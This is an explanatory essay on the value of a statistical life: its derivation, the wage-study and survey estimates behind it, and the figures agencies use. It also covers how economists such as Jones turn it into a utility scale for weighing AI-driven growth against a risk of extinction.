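# Using the value of a statistical life to judge catastrophic risk in decisions about AI

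## What a value of statistical life measures and why it is applied to AI risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of dying. US government agencies have recently put it at about $10 million, and they use it to judge whether a road-safety measure or a limit on air pollution saves enough lives to justify its cost. Several leaders of AI research say that advanced AI could make the world far richer and could also kill everyone. In the past few years, economists have applied the VSL to this problem because it lets them compare the possible gains in wealth and the possible deaths in dollars.

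*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the usual example. In a group of 100,000 people, each person would pay 100 dollars on average to lower their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group could then expect one fewer death that year. Together they would pay 10 million dollars for this reduction, and that total is the VSL. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer (100 / 0.00001 = 10 million).

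Economists call the life "statistical" because nobody in the example knows whose death the money prevents. The figure does not measure the worth of a named person. Spencer Banzhaf, an economist who has written the history of the idea, illustrates this in Marketplace's *How to value a life, statistically speaking* (2019) with a six-year-old girl who has fallen down a well. Rescuers get her out without first asking whether she is worth $10 million or $20 million.

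The VSL measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not what they would pay to avoid certain death. Each person in the example offered only 100 dollars. Someone facing certain death might give up everything they own to escape it, which for most people is far less than 10 million dollars, and the same person might refuse any sum to accept it. Both responses are compatible with a VSL of 10 million dollars. The EPA considered the name misleading and proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, with prices per one-in-a-million chance of death, so that a VSL of 10 million dollars becomes 10 dollars. The agency also notes that its rules typically change a person's risk by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year. The risks people discuss for AI are well above that range.

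### Deriving the figure from a choice under risk

The VSL is based on expected utility theory. Utility is a number that measures how well off a person is at a given level of wealth or consumption. To compare risky options, economists multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and assume that the person prefers the option with the highest total.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar adds less utility the more dollars a person already has. This assumption, called diminishing marginal utility, implies risk aversion. Suppose a coin toss leaves a person with either 50,000 or 150,000 dollars. The average is 100,000, but falling 50,000 below it loses more utility than rising 50,000 above it gains, so the person would accept a smaller sure amount instead. How much smaller depends on the curvature of utility, written gamma. With gamma at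 1, doubling a person's wealth halves the value of the next dollar, and the coin toss is worth a sure amount of about 87,000 dollars. With gamma at 2, doubling wealth cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, and the toss is worth only 75,000.

Now let the bad outcome be death. Write p for the probability of dying during the period, w for wealth, u(w) for the utility of being alive with that wealth, and u′(w) for the utility that one more dollar adds. Set the utility of being dead at zero. Then:

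1. Expected utility is (1 − p) · u(w) + p · 0 = (1 − p) · u(w).
2. If the risk rises by a small amount dp, the payment dw that leaves the person exactly as well off satisfies (1 − p) · u′(w) · dw = u(w) · dp.
3. So VSL = dw/dp = u(w) / [(1 − p) · u′(w)], which is very close to u(w)/u′(w) when p is small.

Dropping the term 1 − p changes a VSL of 10 million dollars by only 400 dollars at a yearly risk of 1 in 25,000, which is about what the average American worker faces on the job.

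The ratio u/u′ divides what a person loses by dying by what an extra dollar is worth to them, which expresses the loss in dollars. Greater wealth raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so richer people have a higher VSL. If AI makes people rich, it will therefore raise their VSL, and a high gamma strengthens this effect.

Because the formula concerns a very small change in risk, willingness to pay (the most a person would give up to remove a risk) and willingness to accept (the least the person would take to bear it) should be the same. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, reports that labor market data support this for small risks.

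The derivation sets the utility of death at zero, which leaves out any concern for heirs or other survivors. It also makes the answer depend on how far the utility of an ordinary life is above zero. We can infer this only from choices that involve a risk of death, not from choices among sums of money.

### How regulators came to use it

The value of a statistical life grew out of a dispute over bomber crews, which Banzhaf (2013) recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*. In 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Air Force asked RAND, then a new think tank, to design a first strike. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended sending large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys. Losses would be heavy, but the analysts had given the crews' lives no weight because they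 had no figure for the value of those lives. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious.

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, then took up the problem in a 1950 memorandum. He wrote that the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 in machines to save a man who would cost $10,000 to replace. There was a limit to such sacrifices, and he argued that planners should value the loss of a man at that limit. Under this approach, the Air Force made the trade-off on its pilots' behalf. Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, still took that view in his 1963 dissertation, where he calculated from the cost of an ejection capsule that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9 million. He also found that pilots accepted a few extra chances in a thousand of dying each year for $2,280 in flight pay, but he did not divide the pay by the risk, which would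 have given a value per life of $491,000 to $983,000.

His supervisor, Thomas Schelling, gave the reason for doing it in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", which argued that a reduction in deaths is worth something "to the people who may die". If their preferences count, an analyst can observe what they give up for small changes in their own risk and add up the amounts. Until then, courts and some economists had valued a life by the earnings lost through death, which gave almost no value to the life of a retiree or a homemaker.

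Officials were slow to adopt the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US General Accounting Office surveyed federal agencies for its *Approaches Toward Valuation of Human Life by Certain Federal Agencies* (1981) and found that they had little in common in how they valued deaths, and that most used no explicit figure as a matter of policy. That changed a year later, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration wanted employers to label dangerous chemicals. The agency regarded life as too sacred to value, so it counted only lost earnings and medical bills. On that basis the rule failed its cost-benefit test, and the White House budget office rejected it. Officials brought in Kip Viscusi to settle the dispute, and he substituted a VSL of 3 million dollars, roughly ten times the agency's "cost of death". The benefits now exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the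 rule.

Other agencies then adopted the method. Viscusi attributes this to the economic reasoning but concedes that the agencies probably also liked a tenfold increase in the measured benefits of their regulations. But in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency considered its earlier valuations too uncertain. Viscusi told Newsday that using a value of zero was "unprecedented".

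### From asteroids to AI

Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, applied this reasoning to human extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He compared what society spends on avoiding a disaster with what the disaster would cost. Parson (2007) gives the numbers in *The Big One*, a long review of the book. An asteroid two kilometers wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of 3 quadrillion dollars at 2 million dollars per life. Governments were spending about 4 million dollars a year on the asteroid threat, which would be sensible if the yearly chance of such a strike were around 1 in 800 million. Scientists' estimates were nearer 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more. He put the loss from human extinction at 600 trillion dollars, after reducing the value of each life because the probability was so small.

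Parson accepted the conclusion about asteroids but had little faith in the method as a general tool, for reasons that also apply to AI. A VSL puts a dollar value on the loss, but the analyst must get the probability from another source. In Posner's example of a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, the expected loss over the machine's lifetime was $500 million on one estimate of the probability, $10 million on another and $10,000 on a third. Parson also pointed out that the comparison leaves out whether the spending would reduce the risk. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the outcome. Posner mentioned superintelligent machines but set them aside as a danger that would need decades of scientific advance.

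Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact large enough to kill everyone, including the value of all the future people who would live if it were prevented. Counting future people makes almost any precaution look worth its cost, but it persuades only readers who already give great weight to people not yet born. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, makes a case that doesn't depend on giving them that weight. It argues that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, supports much more spending on catastrophic risks than they now undertake. Most recent work on AI also starts from the interests of people now alive.

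Economists now use the VSL to address two questions about AI. The first is how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits. In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked what one-time chance of AI killing everyone would be worth taking if AI also raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, illustrated this choice in the Australian Treasury's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) with a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. The second question is how much to pay to make AI safer, taking its arrival as given.

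In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) begins his answer with a simple calculation. At a VSL of 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1% × 10 million = 100,000 dollars per person. US GDP per person is about 85,000 dollars, so people would apparently give up more than a year's GDP per person to remove a 1 percent risk from AI. That is a low risk by the standards of the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

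The 100,000 dollars is less strange than the comparison with GDP makes it look, because it buys protection for the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, while GDP measures a single year's income. Jones estimates that if the danger comes once, at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, the sum could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year. In *Existential AI risk*, a formal response to the paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts its main message. She says it "seems incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly against the threat, though she notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending.

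Still, the multiplication asks a lot of the VSL. A 1 percent risk is a thousand times the one in the EPA's example, and Jones's line prices it at exactly a thousand times as much. In the EPA's example, too, one person dies and 99,999 carry on, whereas extinction leaves either everyone or no one. Whether the 100,000 dollars survives these differences, and what follows for decisions about AI, depends on a series of steps:

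1. Choose an estimate of the VSL from studies of what people do or what they say they would pay.
2. Convert the estimate into a utility scale that includes death, so that extra consumption and extra years of life share a unit.
3. Extend the scale from small risks to large ones, where a person's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they might demand as compensation.
4. Apply it to a decision, either the highest risk worth accepting for AI's benefits or the amount worth spending to lower that risk.
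5. Work out what changes when everyone may die at once, with no survivors to inherit or rebuild.
6. Add a rival. Jones told Gilson (2026) that each AI lab can reason that slowing down would change little, since the others would go on, and that it may be safer than they are. A country can reason the same way, and the risk it should then accept may differ from the risk it would accept alone.

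## How the estimates are made and which one to use

The choice of estimate can triple the value placed on reducing a risk from AI. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, compared the main statistical summaries of the American evidence and found average VSLs from $4.3 million to $13.8 million in 2019 dollars. At those values, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth between $43,000 and $138,000 per person. Much of the gap comes from how researchers obtain and combine the estimates.

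### Inferring the value from wages

Most estimates come from the labor market. Roofers are likelier to die at work than clerks, and if two jobs are otherwise alike, the more dangerous one has to pay more to attract workers. Economists call studies of this extra pay "hedonic wage" studies, because they split a wage into the amounts paid for each feature of a job. A typical study has four steps:

1. Collect the pay, schooling, experience, occupation and other characteristics of a large sample of workers.
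2. Assign each worker the yearly fatality rate of their industry or occupation, from official counts of deaths at work.
3. Fit the equation log(pay) = a + b · risk + c · (other characteristics) + error. The coefficient b is the proportional rise in pay that goes with a rise in risk when the other recorded characteristics stay the same.
4. Multiply b by average pay, which turns it into dollars per unit of risk. That is the VSL.

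Suppose pay is 1.6 percent higher for each extra yearly death per 10,000 workers, and the average worker earns $50,000. The premium is then $800 a year for an added risk of 0.0001, so the value of a statistical life is $800 / 0.0001 = $8 million.

Banzhaf considers these studies especially credible because they combine good pay data and objective death counts with people's actual choices. But $800 is a small part of a $50,000 salary, and many other things affect salaries. A $200 error in the premium changes the VSL by $2 million.

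Unmeasured features of the job are one source of such errors. Dangerous work is often also dirty or exhausting, and it causes injuries as well as deaths. If $200 of the $800 compensates workers for the risk of broken bones, the VSL is really $6 million. Estimates can also be too low. People with talents that the data don't record can earn more, and they may use that advantage to get a safer job. Safe jobs then appear to pay well, and the estimated premium for risk shrinks or turns negative.

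Some studies report negative VSLs. Ikuho Kochi and two colleagues left these out of a 2006 synthesis, and including them lowers the average by 24 percent. Banzhaf argues for including them. Nobody thinks the true value is negative, but sampling error can produce very low estimates as well as very high ones, and the synthesis kept the high ones.

Workers may also misjudge the danger. Extra pay compensates for the risk workers believe they face, but the analyst divides that pay by the risk in the official data. If the workers in the example thought the added risk was only 1 in 20,000, they were trading money for safety at $16 million per life, and the study would report half that.

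The official data also contain errors. The EPA's guidelines warn that wage studies may suffer from considerable measurement error. The choice of data also greatly affects the estimates. In *What Determines the Value of Life?*, Mrozek and Taylor (2002) analyzed American wage studies and estimated what each would have found under good practice, such as controlling for occupation, union membership and non-fatal injuries. In Banzhaf's reading of their results, the average in 2019 dollars is $3.7 million with death counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and $6.5 million with counts from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

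Another problem is that workers sort themselves by how much they mind danger. People who hate it take office jobs, so the extra pay for roofing reflects what it takes to attract the people who mind it least. The average person would probably want more to accept the same risk. This matters for AI because people who mind danger more can't avoid a risk of extinction by changing jobs.

The value may also depend on the kind of risk. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to its guidelines for economic analysis, lists eight characteristics that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, new or catastrophic. AI risk differs from workplace risk on all four. The EPA says that researchers disagree on the size and even the direction of the effects, and it makes no adjustment for them. There is some evidence that people will pay more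 to avoid risks they dread. Banzhaf cites a survey in which Japanese households would pay more to avoid a risk from nuclear power than an equal risk from fossil fuels.

Publication bias affects the whole literature. Estimates from small, noisy studies vary widely, but only the very large ones clearly differ from zero, and authors and journals prefer results that do. The noisiest published estimates therefore tend to be too high. Viscusi (2017), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, corrected for this by measuring how estimates rise with their statistical noise and then predicting what a study would find without that pattern.

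Economists have also studied consumer choices, such as whether to wear a seatbelt or replace a smoke-detector battery. These are real choices too, but researchers have to guess the dollar value of the time and bother involved, so most reviews leave these studies out.

### Asking people what they would pay

Researchers can survey retired people and others missing from wage data, and can ask about the kind of risk a policy would reduce. In a contingent valuation survey, the researcher describes one way of reducing a risk and asks what the respondent would pay for it. In a choice experiment, the respondent chooses among several options that differ in risk and cost, and the researcher infers from the pattern of choices how much the respondent would pay for a lower risk.

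Suppose a survey describes a safety device that lowers the yearly risk of death from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and people say they would pay $600 a year for it on average. Their VSL is $600 / 0.0001 = $6 million. Now suppose the survey describes a device that removes twice as much risk to a second group. These people should be willing to pay nearly $1,200, since both sums are small next to their income. If they would pay only $750, their VSL is $3.75 million.

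James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed contingent valuation studies in 1999 and found that the amounts people said they would pay usually rose much less than in proportion to the risk removed. Many people seem to name a sum that feels right for "more safety", so the VSL depends on the size of the risk reduction the researcher chose. This is a serious weakness for work on AI, which has to extend the estimates to much larger risks.

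In the main syntheses, surveys give lower values than wage studies, even though survey respondents can name high figures without having to pay them. In Banzhaf's reconstruction of the Kochi synthesis, surveys average $2.8 million and wage studies $9.6 million, in the original study's dollars. The EPA's official figure comes from 26 estimates. The five from surveys average $6.2 million and the 21 from wages $11.7 million, in 2022 dollars. If the amount people say they would pay doesn't rise in proportion to the reduction in risk, surveys that offer relatively large reductions will produce low VSLs, though that may not fully explain the gap.

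### What the syntheses find

*The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies from 10 countries and remains a standard reference. Viscusi's later paper covers far more American estimates but no surveys. In 2016, Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt instead selected nine studies that met their quality criteria. The table gives the American results as Banzhaf reports them, adjusted for inflation but not for growth in real incomes.

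| Synthesis | Evidence | Average VSL (millions of 2019 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Mrozek and Taylor | 91 estimates from US wage studies | 3.7 or 6.5, depending on the death counts |
| Viscusi and Aldy | 45 US estimates | 9.1 |
| Kochi and colleagues | 45 wage studies and surveys from rich countries | 8.0, or 6.1 with negative estimates included |
| Robinson and Hammitt | 6 wage studies and 3 surveys | 8.9 |
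| Viscusi | 818 estimates from 42 US wage studies | 6.7 for the whole sample |

Viscusi's average depends heavily on which estimates go into it. It falls to $3.9 million when it includes only the best estimate from each study that used the most reliable death counts. Adjusting those studies to best practice raises it to $4.7 million, and applying the same kind of adjustment to the whole sample gives $12.3 million. These figures all come from one paper, with one correction for publication bias.

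Banzhaf combined the five syntheses instead of choosing one. He gave each a weight, doubling the weight on Viscusi's because it is the most recent. A computer then picked a synthesis at random according to the weights, drew a value from that synthesis's distribution, and repeated this many times. After an adjustment for income growth, the draws average $8.0 million in 2019 dollars, and 90 percent of them lie between $2.4 million and $14.0 million. With equal weights and the older reviews by the EPA and the Department of Transportation added, the average rises to $8.9 million.

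The weights are a matter of judgment, as Banzhaf says, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the studies share. For example, if workers who are more tolerant of danger dominate every wage sample, the average has the same bias. But unlike a single study's margin of error, the range shows how much competent reviewers disagree.

The OECD's 2012 review used only surveys, which came from many countries. It recommended a much lower range for OECD members of $1.5 million to $4.5 million in 2005 dollars, or about $2 million to $6 million in 2019 dollars.

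### What governments use

US agencies now use higher figures than Banzhaf's. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, according to the version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) effective from March 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026).

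| Government body | Central value | Prices of | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | 9 wage studies |
| US Department of Health and Human Services | $14.1 million for 2026 (range $6.6–21.5 million) | 2025 | Robinson and Hammitt's 9 studies |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | $10.7 million | 2022 | 26 estimates published from 1974 to 1991 |
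| UK Treasury | just under £2 million | 2018 | mainly surveys |

The two figures that exceed $14 million are older estimates adjusted upward, not the result of newer evidence. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since raised it by 56 percent for inflation and growth in real incomes. HHS has done much the same with the $9.0 million that Robinson and Hammitt recommended in 2013 dollars.

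The EPA's studies are much older. Their estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars, and the agency concedes they may reflect outdated attitudes to risk. It proposed criteria for choosing newer studies in a white paper, EPA (2016), but its scientific advisers asked for substantial revisions and it never adopted the update. The EPA's figure would be about $11.8 million in 2025 prices.

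Britain's figure is unusually low. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, uses the Department for Transport's value for preventing a road death. That value was about $2.6 million at the 2018 exchange rate, even though it also includes lost output and medical costs. The US Department of Transportation used $10.5 million for the same year. British incomes were only about 30 percent lower than American ones, so income explains little of the gap. Britain's use of surveys probably explains more of it.

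In its economic analysis of a rule for gas-burning turbines, the EPA (2026) explained why it no longer puts a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency argued that its earlier point estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision" and said it would report only the change in emissions until it had more confidence in its models. According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), an email extended the policy to all proposals from the EPA's air office.

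The turbine analysis mentions the valuation of deaths as one uncertainty among many, but most of its argument concerns how many deaths a ton of pollution causes. It does not withdraw the VSL, and the EPA's 2024 guidelines still recommend the $10.7 million figure wherever an analysis counts lives saved.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that several scientific panels had reviewed its methods. Hubbell has a stake in the dispute because he led the EPA team that built the software for these estimates. But the report also makes the strong point that costs are uncertain too, and the EPA still put dollar figures on them. The EPA's turbine analysis found net savings of $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3 percent discount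 rate, but gave no dollar figure for health effects.

The omission can reverse a conclusion. The EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for power plants in September 2026. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the health benefits lost to the repeal were worth more than twice the agency's estimate of the savings.

The EPA's argument would also rule out using the VSL for AI, because the evidence linking fine particles to deaths is far better than any evidence on the probability of extinction. Anyone who does these calculations for AI has to believe that a wide range of dollar values is more useful than no figure.

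In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to test its rules with a VSL for people under 18 that was twice the adult figure, or about $26 million. It withdrew the policy in February 2026. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the doubling relied on a handful of surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and would have halved the value of a person's safety on their eighteenth birthday. The VSL varies with age among adults, but US agencies generally apply one figure to everyone.

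### How the value changes with income

How much growth from AI would raise the VSL depends on the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. Viscusi and Aldy compared studies across countries and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. More recent international comparisons, including one by Viscusi and Clayton Masterman in 2017, suggest about 1.0, with higher elasticities in poorer countries.

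In a 2004 study, Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn instead tracked pay for dangerous work in the United States from 1940 to 1980, as the country grew richer, and found an elasticity of about 1.5. Banzhaf considers it an open question how the two kinds of evidence relate. A comparison at one date may understate the effect of income, because a person's income this year is a poor guide to their lifetime income. But the long-run result comes from one country over four decades in which much else changed, including the accuracy of the data on deaths at work.

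HHS and the Department of Transportation use an income elasticity of 1.0 for the value of a statistical life. The EPA uses a range from 0.08 to 1.0, with 0.4 as the most likely value. Banzhaf argues for 1.0 on the grounds that if people spend all of a 1 percent rise in income, their total spending rises by 1 percent, so the elasticities of all goods must average 1. That makes 1.0 a sensible default for safety, though it doesn't show that safety's elasticity equals the average.

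The choice of elasticity makes little difference for ordinary regulation. HHS expects real earnings to grow by about 1.1 percent a year, which raises its VSL from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. Jones's scenario for AI has growth of 10 percent a year. After ten years at that rate, a VSL of $10 million would become about $15 million with an elasticity of 0.4, $26 million with 1.0 and $42 million with 1.5. The long-run elasticity is the relevant one for AI because the question is how one society's valuation changes as it grows richer, but that elasticity also has the least evidence behind it.

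The elasticity also limits how curved the utility function can be. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2023) calculates that elasticities of 0.5 to 1 imply a curvature (gamma) of only about 0.3 to 0.8.

### Transferring the figure to other countries

Most countries have few reliable estimates of their own, so analysts often adjust the American one:

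VSL in country B = US VSL × (income in B / US income)^elasticity

This example assumes a US VSL of $10 million and GDP per person of about $85,000 in the United States, $53,000 in Britain and $2,700 in India.

| Elasticity | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $7.9 million | $1.8 million |
| 1.0 | $6.2 million | $320,000 |
| 1.5 | $4.9 million | $57,000 |

The British figure varies by a factor of 1.6 across the table, and the Indian figure by a factor of more than 30. None of the British values is close to the British government's own figure, so using the formula for another country means adopting the American reliance on wage studies as well as the American number.

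A lower VSL in India means that people there have less money to spend on safety, not that their deaths matter less. But at an elasticity of 1.0, a worldwide total that used local values would count one American death as much as 31 Indian deaths. For a risk that everyone faces, it is better to ask what share of their income people would give up to avoid it. With an elasticity of 1.0, the VSL is about 118 years' income in all three countries, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about 1.2 years' income in each. At 0.5, Indians would give up a much larger share of their income than Americans, and at 1.5 a much smaller one.

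### Choosing a figure

For the United States, $10 million in 2025 dollars is a reasonable central value. It is Banzhaf's average of $8.0 million, raised by about a quarter for inflation since 2019. The same adjustment turns his 90 percent range into about $3 million to $18 million. Jones's figure of $100,000 for a 1 percent risk then ranges from $30,000 to $180,000.

Someone who trusts Robinson and Hammitt's selection of studies more than Banzhaf's average could start from the official $14 million instead. A result that holds at $14 million but not at $10 million depends too much on the choice of VSL to support a decision. The VSL and the income it is compared with should come from the same year and country. For future or foreign incomes, analysts can start with an income elasticity of 1.0 and then check whether the result holds at 0.5 and 1.5.

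The range reflects disagreement only about how to value small risks. Mrozek and Taylor recommend estimating the VSL at a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is typical of the jobs in wage studies but more than twice what the average American worker faces. A 1 percent risk from AI spread evenly over ten years would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the typical risk in those studies. If people faced the full 1 percent at once, the risk would be a hundred times the typical risk in those studies.

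## Converting an estimate into a utility scale that includes death

A VSL of $10 million gives the price of a small risk of death. To weigh AI's benefits against a chance of extinction, an analyst also has to know how much a person loses by dying compared with what they gain by becoming two or ten times richer. The usual utility functions can't provide this comparison, because economists designed them for choices among sums of money.

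The coin toss between $50,000 and $150,000 is worth a sure $87,000 to someone with a gamma of 1. Adding 100 to the utility of every amount of money raises the utility of the toss and the sure sum equally, so the person ranks them as before. Functions that differ only by a constant describe the same attitude to money, and no study of insurance or investment can show which one is correct. The constant matters when death is a possible outcome, because it raises the utility of being alive with any amount of money but doesn't change the utility of death.

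Economists commonly write the utility of consuming an amount c as c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is gamma, or as the natural logarithm of c when gamma is 1. With gamma at 2 this becomes −1/c, which is below zero however rich the person is. If death counts as zero, everyone would then be better off dead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind his 2024 article, avoids this by adding a constant:

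u(c) = constant + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Jones used the same function in an earlier paper, "Life and Growth", to model a person deciding whether to do research that would probably raise consumption but might kill them. Assigning death a utility of zero is a convention, since he could have picked any other number and shifted the constant to match. The function depends on the difference in utility between death and an ordinary life, which can be calculated from the VSL.

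### From $10 million to a constant

The conversion has four steps:

1. Divide the VSL by the years a typical person has left. For a 40-year-old American with 40 years to live, $10 million / 40 = $250,000, the value of a life-year.
2. Divide that by one year's consumption per person, which Jones puts at about $40,000. The ratio, v, is 6.25, and he rounds it to 6.
3. Write the same ratio in terms of utility. A year of life is worth u(c) in utility, or u(c)/u′(c) in consumption, so v = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).
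4. Measure consumption in multiples of today's level, so that c = 1 now. An extra unit of consumption then adds utility at a rate of 1 whatever gamma is, and v is simply u(1). Choose the constant that makes u(1) equal 6.

With gamma at 2 the constant is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/c. With gamma at 1 the constant is 6 and utility is 6 + log c.

One unit on this scale is worth $40,000 to someone at today's level of consumption. The scale should therefore reproduce the EPA's example of a person who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Someone with 40 years left has 40 × 6 = 240 units to lose. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of 0.0024 units, or $96. This is $4 less than in the EPA's example because v was rounded down to 6.

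The table shows the utility of one year of life at different levels of consumption.

| Gamma | Utility function | Today | Twice today's consumption | Ten times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 6 | 6.69 | 8.30 | no limit |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.50 | 6.90 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.38 | just under 6.5 | 6.5 |

In every row, death means losing 6 units of utility a year. With gamma at 2, becoming ten times richer adds 0.9 units, and becoming infinitely rich adds only 1. Economists call such a function bounded because utility never passes a ceiling. With gamma at 1, there is no ceiling, and every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 units.

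The VSL determines only how much utility is lost through death. The gain from extra consumption depends on gamma alone, and when gamma is 2, it can't exceed 1 unit. At a VSL of $3 million, the bottom of the plausible range, the loss from death is about 1.9 units a year, and unlimited wealth would make up for more than half of it. At $18 million, the loss is about 11 units a year, and unlimited wealth would make up for less than a tenth of it.

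On the same scale, an extra year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units. To gain as much from higher consumption alone, a person would need to consume ten times as much as today for nearly seven years if gamma is 2, or about two and a half years if gamma is 1. AI that cured diseases could therefore be worth more than AI that only made people rich, especially if gamma is high. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk, so its value does not shrink as people get richer.

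### How firm the 6 is

Jones uses a different ratio in his 2025 paper on spending to make AI safer. He keeps the VSL at $10 million but divides it by 2023 consumption per person, $56,000, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 per life-year over 40 years. He states the ratio for a whole life because the paper compares spending now with the loss of all a person's remaining years.

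The lower ratio better matches a VSL of $10 million in recent prices. Someone who prefers the official figure of about $14 million can keep the ratio of 6, since $14 million / 40 / $56,000 = 6.25.

Dividing by 40 also gives a year of life four decades from now the same weight as next year. Jones's 2025 paper discounts the future by about 1 percent a year. At that rate, the 40 years count as about 33, a life-year is worth about $300,000, and v is about 7.6 with consumption at $40,000. At 3 percent, the 40 years count as about 23, a life-year is worth about $430,000, and v is about 10.8 with the same consumption. The choice of discount rate can therefore move v more than the change in the consumption figure does.

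### Anchoring the scale at subsistence

The constant also fixes a level of consumption at which life is no better than death. With gamma at 2, utility reaches zero at one-seventh of today's American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they do not behave as if they would be better off dead. The scale also looks wrong at somewhat higher consumption. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued that a year of life should be worth at least that year's consumption, but on this scale v is below 1 for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year.

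This does little harm in a calculation about average Americans becoming richer, because that calculation uses the scale only from today's consumption upward. But it makes the scale unusable for adding up utility across the world's population, including its poorest people.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start from the bottom of the scale instead. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, written C here, and use the function

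u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

This equals zero when C is 1. Below that level the person dies, and death also has a utility of zero. This anchor doesn't need a VSL and never gives survival a lower utility than death, but it assumes that living on the edge of starvation is no better than being dead.

Apart from the units, this is the same curve that Jones uses. Once gamma is fixed, choosing v determines the consumption level at which utility is zero, and choosing that level determines v:

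v = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1), or log C when gamma is 1

The two approaches therefore give the same scale only if the VSL and the subsistence level are consistent with each other. They are far from consistent in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. That would put subsistence for an average American at about a dollar a year. The table shows the results of using each anchor, assuming consumption of $40,000 a year and 40 remaining years of life.

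| Gamma | Yearly consumption at which life equals death, if v is 6 | v, if people consume 47,000 times the minimum | VSL implied by that v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 10.8 | $17 million |
| 1.5 | $2,500 | 430 | $690 million |
| 2 | $5,700 | 47,000 | $75 billion |

With gamma at 1, the subsistence anchor gives a VSL near the top of the plausible range. With gamma at 2, the average American worker would demand $3 million a year in extra pay to accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in 25,000. People today would already have 99.998 percent of the highest utility possible, so more money would be worth almost nothing to them. Growiec and Prettner prefer a gamma above 1 and find that hardly any extinction risk is then worth taking, but this result depends heavily on the dollar-a-year threshold.

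A more realistic minimum brings the anchors closer together. If subsistence were $1,000 a year, a gamma of 2 would give a v of 39. A v of 6 would require a gamma of about 1.25. A gamma of 2 can match either the American VSL or a believable subsistence level, but not both.

### Testing the scale against incomes

Jones chose the constant to match today's VSL, so the match isn't evidence for the scale. A better test is whether the scale correctly predicts how the VSL changes as people get richer.

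The VSL is proportional to u/u′. When consumption rises by 1 percent, u rises by 1/v percent and u′ falls by gamma percent, so the ratio rises by the sum of the two. If consumption rises in line with income, then

income elasticity of the VSL = gamma + 1/v

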